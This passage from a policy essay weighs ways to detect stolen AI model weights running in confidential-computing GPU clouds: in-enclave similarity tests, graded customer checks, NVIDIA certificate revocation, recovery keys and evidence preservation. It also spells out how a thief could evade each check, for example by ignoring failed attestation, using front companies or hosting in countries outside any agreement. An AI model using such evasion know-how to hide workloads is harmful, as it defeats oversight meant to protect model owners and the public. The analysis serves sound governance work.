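Many customers choose confidential mode because they don't want to trust anyone with their data. The hospital would have to let other people's code run next to its own model, and a mistake in that code could expose the model or, worse, patient records. Even if the code worked perfectly, a government could later use the same system to look for other things, such as a model it had banned or a dissident group's model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling the use of AI chips would have significant potential for abuse.

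They reply that good design can greatly reduce this potential. They would require several major states to approve any rules that the hardware enforces. They also argue that devices which only verify claims, without enforcing anything, give states no coercive power they don't already have. This second argument is less convincing if providers refuse to serve tenants who won't supply the proof, since verification is then compulsory in practice.

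The inspection reveals very little, because the code is public, the result is a single yes or no, and the inspection can take place before any patient data reaches the machine. Breaking into the hardware, by contrast, would expose everything in its memory.

But the reference weights have to stay secret, which weakens this reply. The hospital's experts could read the inspection code and confirm that it compares two sets of weights, but they could not tell whose model the second set came from. A regulator could substitute the dissidents' model for the laboratory's without changing the code.

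Overseers could make such a substitution harder by publishing a hash of each reference before its first use, having a second, independent body confirm in confidence that the reference came from the laboratory, and logging every inspection. Schnabl and colleagues' signed results already include a hash of the audit data, so an outsider could check that every tenant was checked against the same reference. Customers would still have to trust the people who approve the references, but not the cloud provider or everyone with access to the machine.

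Honest customers would also want to know what happens after a false alarm. A hospital would have good reason to choose another provider if a coincidence in eight numbers could cost it its diagnostic model overnight. Giving customers the right to the second, more accurate test before their service is interrupted would probably do more to win their acceptance than further technical assurances.

### Countries that refuse to require it

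A thief won't volunteer for inspection, so these designs need a rule that covers all confidential tenants, or at least those who rent whole servers. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight by cloud providers depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Gomes similarly argues that restrictions on open models may push users toward unsupervised providers.

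Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centers) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. An agreement among a few dozen governments could therefore cover most of the public cloud outside China, but getting all of them to join would be hard.

A host state might have legitimate reasons to refuse. Most of the references would probably come from American laboratories, so the state would be making its own companies run inspection code on their customers' machines largely to benefit foreign competitors. It might also want to attract customers by promising stronger privacy. Letting each country appoint its own inspectors and approve the code would address some of these concerns, but not the commercial one.

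A state that had stolen a model could then look for a host in a country that had stayed out. It would still need at least one full server with confidential mode, and a provider willing to risk losing its supply of NVIDIA chips if the United States found out.

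## Limiting who gets confidential mode, revoking certificates and holding recovery keys

Inspection inside the TEE needs approved code, reference weights and a rule that many countries accept. A provider that wants to act sooner can limit which customers get confidential mode, since it already controls that. The chip maker has some influence too, because it runs the services that tenants use to check their GPUs. Lawmakers could also require a means of access for courts.

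### Deciding who gets confidential mode

Confidential computing does not guarantee that a workload will keep running, so the provider can refuse to start a customer's virtual machine, as NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes. Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as "highly feasible", but thought a provider could not yet stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

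The provider can therefore choose which customers get confidential mode, but not which models they run. A reasonable policy would have the provider require more of customers as they rent more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log usage and deny unverified users computing power above set thresholds. Its thresholds are meant for training frontier models, so they would have to be far lower to affect someone who only runs one.

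They should also count memory instead of speed, because memory determines whether a model fits. At 4 bits per weight, the assumed trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes. A cap of 500 gigabytes of confidential GPU memory per customer would allow

500 ÷ 141 ≈ 3.5, so three H200s

500 ÷ 288 ≈ 1.7, so one B300

The hospital's 70-gigabyte model fits easily under this cap. The table shows how a graded policy might work, with limits chosen only for illustration.

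| What the customer wants in confidential mode | What the provider asks for | Cost to a hospital | Cost to an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 GB of GPU memory | Verified identity | Some paperwork | Little, but enough only for small models |
| One whole server | Also its ultimate owners and a stated purpose | A delay if it needs a larger model | Has to describe unreleased work in general terms |
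| More servers, or one server if the answers raise doubts | Also proof of what it runs, by attested disclosure | Approved software, and a risk of false alarms | Approved software on many machines, and slower updates |

The second grade is the weak point, since a thief needs only one or a few servers. Asking everyone who rents a whole server for proof would close this gap, but it would burden many ordinary businesses. Asking only when there are doubts about the customer would burden fewer of them, but a state with a convincing front company might not raise any doubts.

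Heim and colleagues point out that customers can falsify much of the information providers use to identify them. For risky customers, they suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. A provider could do this for a few hundred customers, but hardly for all of them. Providers would also need to share some information, because one provider's cap does not limit what a customer rents from others.

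A stated purpose is hard to verify in confidential mode, but a false one gives the provider grounds to end the contract.

Providers could ask about ownership and purpose when a customer requests a higher GPU quota. Microsoft already applies quotas to its confidential GPU machines, and a free account's quota is too small for even one.

### What tighter access costs honest customers

Some hospitals could not use the cloud without confidential mode. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite gematik, the German body that certifies digital health systems. Gematik requires TEEs for several uses, including electronic patient records, and the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to reach the cryptographic keys. A hospital service under these rules could not switch to an ordinary machine while it waited for approval. *C8s* (2026) describes a similar need among legal,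 financial and national-security users.

Leading AI laboratories consider confidential computing essential for protecting their most capable models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Rules that pushed them back to ordinary machines would make those models easier to steal. A provider could probably exempt the well-known laboratories from most of the checks. A new company with few employees, foreign investors and an unreleased model would have a much harder time, because on paper it looks much like a front company.

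*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have called identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. But these checks reveal much less than inspecting the workload does, and customers who want their data kept secret may not need to hide their names.

Providers may already have more control than their customers realize. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud companies control critical parts of the software that CVM customers have to trust, and that some intervene in attestation. A provider might be able to build an oversight function into those parts. But that would confirm the researchers' complaint that the provider is not really excluded, and would give customers like the German hospitals reason to leave.

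### What happens when NVIDIA revokes a certificate

NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, which sounds like a remote off switch but is much weaker. Suppose the company revoked the certificate of the GPU that the hospital rents:

1. The hospital's verifier sends the certificate's serial number to NVIDIA's status service. As NVIDIA's *API Documentation* explains, the answer is "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
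2. The answer is "revoked", so the check fails. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement.
3. The hospital's key server refuses to release the key for the weights.

Revoking a certificate changes nothing inside the GPU. NVIDIA lets the user, or the user's management software, set the GPU to "ready" after attestation. Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* has tenants do this themselves after every restart. A tenant can therefore ignore a failed attestation check and still use the GPU.

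A tenant whose GPU has a revoked certificate loses NVIDIA's assurance that the GPU is genuine and uncompromised. This matters to a thief who wants to hide from the host, because the revocation might mean someone has extracted the chip's key and can imitate the GPU. A cautious thief would probably refuse the machine, but could rent another one.

Revocation also does not take effect immediately. The sample response to a revocation check in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for 24 hours, and NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a function that lets a verifier store responses for a configurable period. Tenants usually check only at startup, so a session already running could continue for months. Sakurai warns that makers may also need time to process a report of a compromised machine.

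A more basic problem is that revocation applies to a chip, even when the suspect is a customer. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of the eight GPUs in a suspicious customer's server, the next tenant would get a server with revoked certificates. Revocation makes more sense against a provider that refuses to cooperate. Revoking the certificates of all its GPUs would ruin its confidential computing business, because careful customers would no longer send their keys there. But this would also cut off every hospital that uses confidential computing in that cloud, and NVIDIA would have to know which chips the provider owned.

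Revocation normally warns customers of a security failure, and using it this way could make it less effective. If customers came to see revocations as political, some would start to ignore the real warnings. NVIDIA could at least make clear why it revoked a certificate. Its *GPU Claims* lists the reason for a revocation separately from the certificate's status, and the internet standard for certificates has different codes for a compromised key, a temporary hold and a withdrawn privilege.

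NVIDIA can also revoke a driver or firmware version, and users then have to switch to another one. Revocation affects everyone who uses that version, so it cannot be used to target a single tenant. It might help a regulator introduce a new safeguard. If NVIDIA built the safeguard into new firmware, revoking older versions would move honest tenants to the new firmware.

Revocation also affects the inspections described earlier. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that when a maker revokes a version of the platform, audit certificates issued under it no longer pass verification. Someone then has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine. After a serious flaw, an overseer might have to reinspect every confidential tenant at about the same time.

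### Checking offline, and what NVIDIA learns

NVIDIA's influence depends on tenants contacting its services. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that even the local verifier gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's online services. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* says that verification can be done offline, which is partly true because a verifier can check signatures and compare hashes on its own computer.

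Reference values are easy to store because they are public and tied to a driver or firmware version. Verification works offline, but certificate status goes out of date, and a verifier without a connection cannot learn of new revocations. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a local store of both kinds of data for sites cut off from the internet, which is available to customers that sign an agreement. NVIDIA requires companies that store this data for their own customers to pass on revocations promptly.

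A request for reference values identifies only a product and a version, according to NVIDIA's documentation, but a status request can identify a single chip. NVIDIA's terms also allow it to collect the requester's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. The address could belong to the provider's network or to a key server the tenant runs elsewhere, depending on who runs the check.

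A court could combine NVIDIA's records with the provider's to see when a particular tenant had attested a particular GPU. A regulator could also estimate how many confidential GPUs were in use. NVIDIA says it deletes the data when it no longer needs it for purposes such as security and troubleshooting, so a regulator would have to require NVIDIA to keep the records longer. Attestation checks answered from a local store might never reach NVIDIA.

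The license for commercial use also requires companies that sell confidential services to keep complete records of their use of NVIDIA's software for at least three years, and NVIDIA may audit them. The purpose is to collect fees, but a court could ask for the same records.

### Recovery keys for courts

A recovery key would let an authorized body open a tenant's protected workload. It would give a court the model's weights and perhaps the prompts, which could show who had used the model and for what. No other lawful design offers evidence this good. James Comey, then director of the FBI, made a related argument about encrypted phones. He wanted companies to plan for court orders when they designed a product, because improvising afterward works badly and sometimes fails. A provider that attacks its own servers to carry out a warrant would be improvising.

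Governments have tried this before. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which it would have had a key. Industry and some US allies resisted, and the push for such systems ended in 2000. When the idea returned, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, a group of 15 computer scientists and security experts, raised three technical objections:

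- Secure systems delete keys right after use, so that a thief who steals a key later cannot read earlier messages. Guaranteed access would reverse this practice.
- Access features make systems more complex, which creates new flaws. Police would mostly use these features in secret, which makes them hard to test.
- Whoever stores the keys becomes a target, and a thief who gets them can read everything that the police can.

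They thought jurisdiction might be an even greater obstacle, because other countries would demand the same access. They also doubted that the need was as great as officials claimed. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that wiretaps could become useless within three years, but electronic surveillance has since become more effective.

Later events have mostly strengthened their case. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. In 2021 many of the same experts wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a paper against software that scans the contents of people's phones, and warned that governments could expand such scanning to other material.

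The case for recovery keys is stronger for rented servers than for phones. Only a few companies make the chips for confidential computing, whereas Abelson and colleagues had in mind hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. The server also stays in a known building, so a recovery feature could require someone to be physically present. It could also require several institutions to combine their parts of a key. The group considered such precautions impractical for phones and messages because the police wanted rapid access, but a court investigating a stolen model could perhaps wait a few days.

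However, there is no single key to deposit. Each CVM has its own temporary memory key, and a firewall rather than a key protects the GPU's memory, so the makers would have to build a new access mechanism. A tenant could instead deposit the key to its weight file, but the court would need proof that it was the right key. That proof requires approved software in the CVM, which could instead run a similarity test and reveal only a yes or no.

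The danger to AI laboratories seems a decisive reason not to have recovery keys. A recovery feature that opened the thief's server would also open every server on which a laboratory protected its own weights the same way. A state able to steal one frontier model would have a strong reason to go after the recovery keys, which could give it all of them. Heim and colleagues counted it as an advantage that confidential computing could keep governments from forcing providers to hand over sensitive data, since this would help customers trust foreign clouds. Recovery keys would remove that advantage and would probably cause more thefts than they helped solve.

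### Suspending a tenant without losing the evidence

Ending a suspected tenant's session destroys the readable weights, so a court has to decide what to preserve before the provider acts.

A copy of a CVM's encrypted memory is nearly useless as evidence. The tenant never has the memory key, which Gu and colleagues describe as temporary, so the copy would stay unreadable even if the tenant later cooperated.

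The encrypted weight file on the provider's disks is more useful, because somebody has the key. If investigators later found the key on a seized computer, or an insider gave it to them, they could decrypt the file and compare it with the laboratory's weights. The provider should copy the file before the tenant has any reason to delete it.

Pausing the CVM may be better than ending it, because the weights should stay in place as long as the machine has power and nobody resets the GPU. During the pause, a judge could order the tenant to submit to an inspection. But the tenant would notice the interruption, and there seems to be no published test of how long a confidential GPU session survives a pause. Even a short pause could be serious for a hospital treating patients. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder steps, such as reducing a customer's computing power during a review, and a way to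 appeal.

The provider's billing records are harder for a tenant to manipulate. They show which hardware the customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on what it could have done. If a customer rented a server of eight H200s for 90 days, the most it could have performed is

8 × 1,979 × 10¹² operations per second × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations

The former US export category for model weights started at 10²⁶ operations, about 800 times as many. The bill would disprove a tenant's claim to have trained a frontier model from scratch on this server, but not a claim to have trained it elsewhere.

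Traffic logs add the addresses that connected to the server, the times and the amounts of data, which might lead investigators to the people who operated or used the model. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the government require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, with an extension of another 90, while it seeks a court order. Such a request doesn't require the provider to record anything new, so an overseer who wants detailed traffic logs would need a rule that requires them. The logs would also show which clinics use the hospital's model and when.

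These records can connect a suspect to a server and its users, but they cannot identify the model. They are most useful when suspicion comes from another source, such as a laboratory that recognizes its model in a public service.

### Comparing the designs

The table covers the oversight designs considered so far, including those that seem unwise. Only two of them, breaking the hardware and holding recovery keys, can reliably identify a modified copy of a stolen model without the tenant's cooperation, and both put every other tenant at risk.

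| Design | What it reveals | To whom | What it misses | Who must cooperate | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks | Who the customer is | Provider | The model; a convincing front company | Provider | Paperwork and delay |
| Graded access to confidential mode | Identity, size of the rental, stated purpose | Provider | A thief with good cover, or a small enough model | Ideally all providers | Highest for new companies and for customers that need whole servers |
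| Power measurement and test tasks | Type of work, or how busy the GPU is | Provider | Which model is running | Provider; also the tenant for test tasks | False alarms |
| Traffic or emission signatures | A possible match with a known model | Provider or a trusted third party | Models without a reference; perhaps copies on different software | Provider and the robbed laboratory | Could expose what other tenants do; false alarms |
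| Querying a public service | Whether its answers resemble the laboratory's model | Laboratory | Private use | Laboratory; provider to trace the server | Almost none |
| Breaking the hardware | Potentially the weights and all other data | Provider or state | Chips on which the attack fails | Someone with access to the machine | Puts every tenant's secrets at risk |
| Certificates tying a processor to its owner | Which organization has the machine | Verifier | The model; a dishonest provider | Provider | Very small delay |
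| Hash of the weights | An exact copy of a listed model | Provider or regulator | Any altered copy | Tenant and laboratories | Approved software; discloses a hash |
| Similarity test inside a TEE | Yes or no | Regulator and provider | Distilled models and some altered copies | Tenant, laboratories and regulator | Approved software; false alarms |
| Public software log | The software, and hashes of the weights if it records them | Anyone | Altered copies | Tenant, provider and auditors | Published or audited code; slower updates |
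| Guarantee processor | Signed summaries of the chip's work | Verifier | Who owns the weights, unless it has a reference | Chip makers and providers | New hardware; unknown loss of speed |
| Certificate revocation | Nothing about the workload | Nobody | Tenants who ignore it, and sessions already running | Chip maker | Every later user of the chip loses assurance |
| Chip maker's attestation records | Which GPUs tenants checked, and when | Chip maker, and a court on request | The model; checks answered from a local store | Chip maker and provider | Some loss of privacy |
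| Recovery keys | The weights and perhaps the prompts | Court | Chips without the feature | Chip makers and governments | A leaked key would expose everyone |
| Suspension and preserved records | Who rented what, and whom the server contacted | Court | The model, unless someone finds the key to the file | Provider | An outage if the suspicion is wrong |
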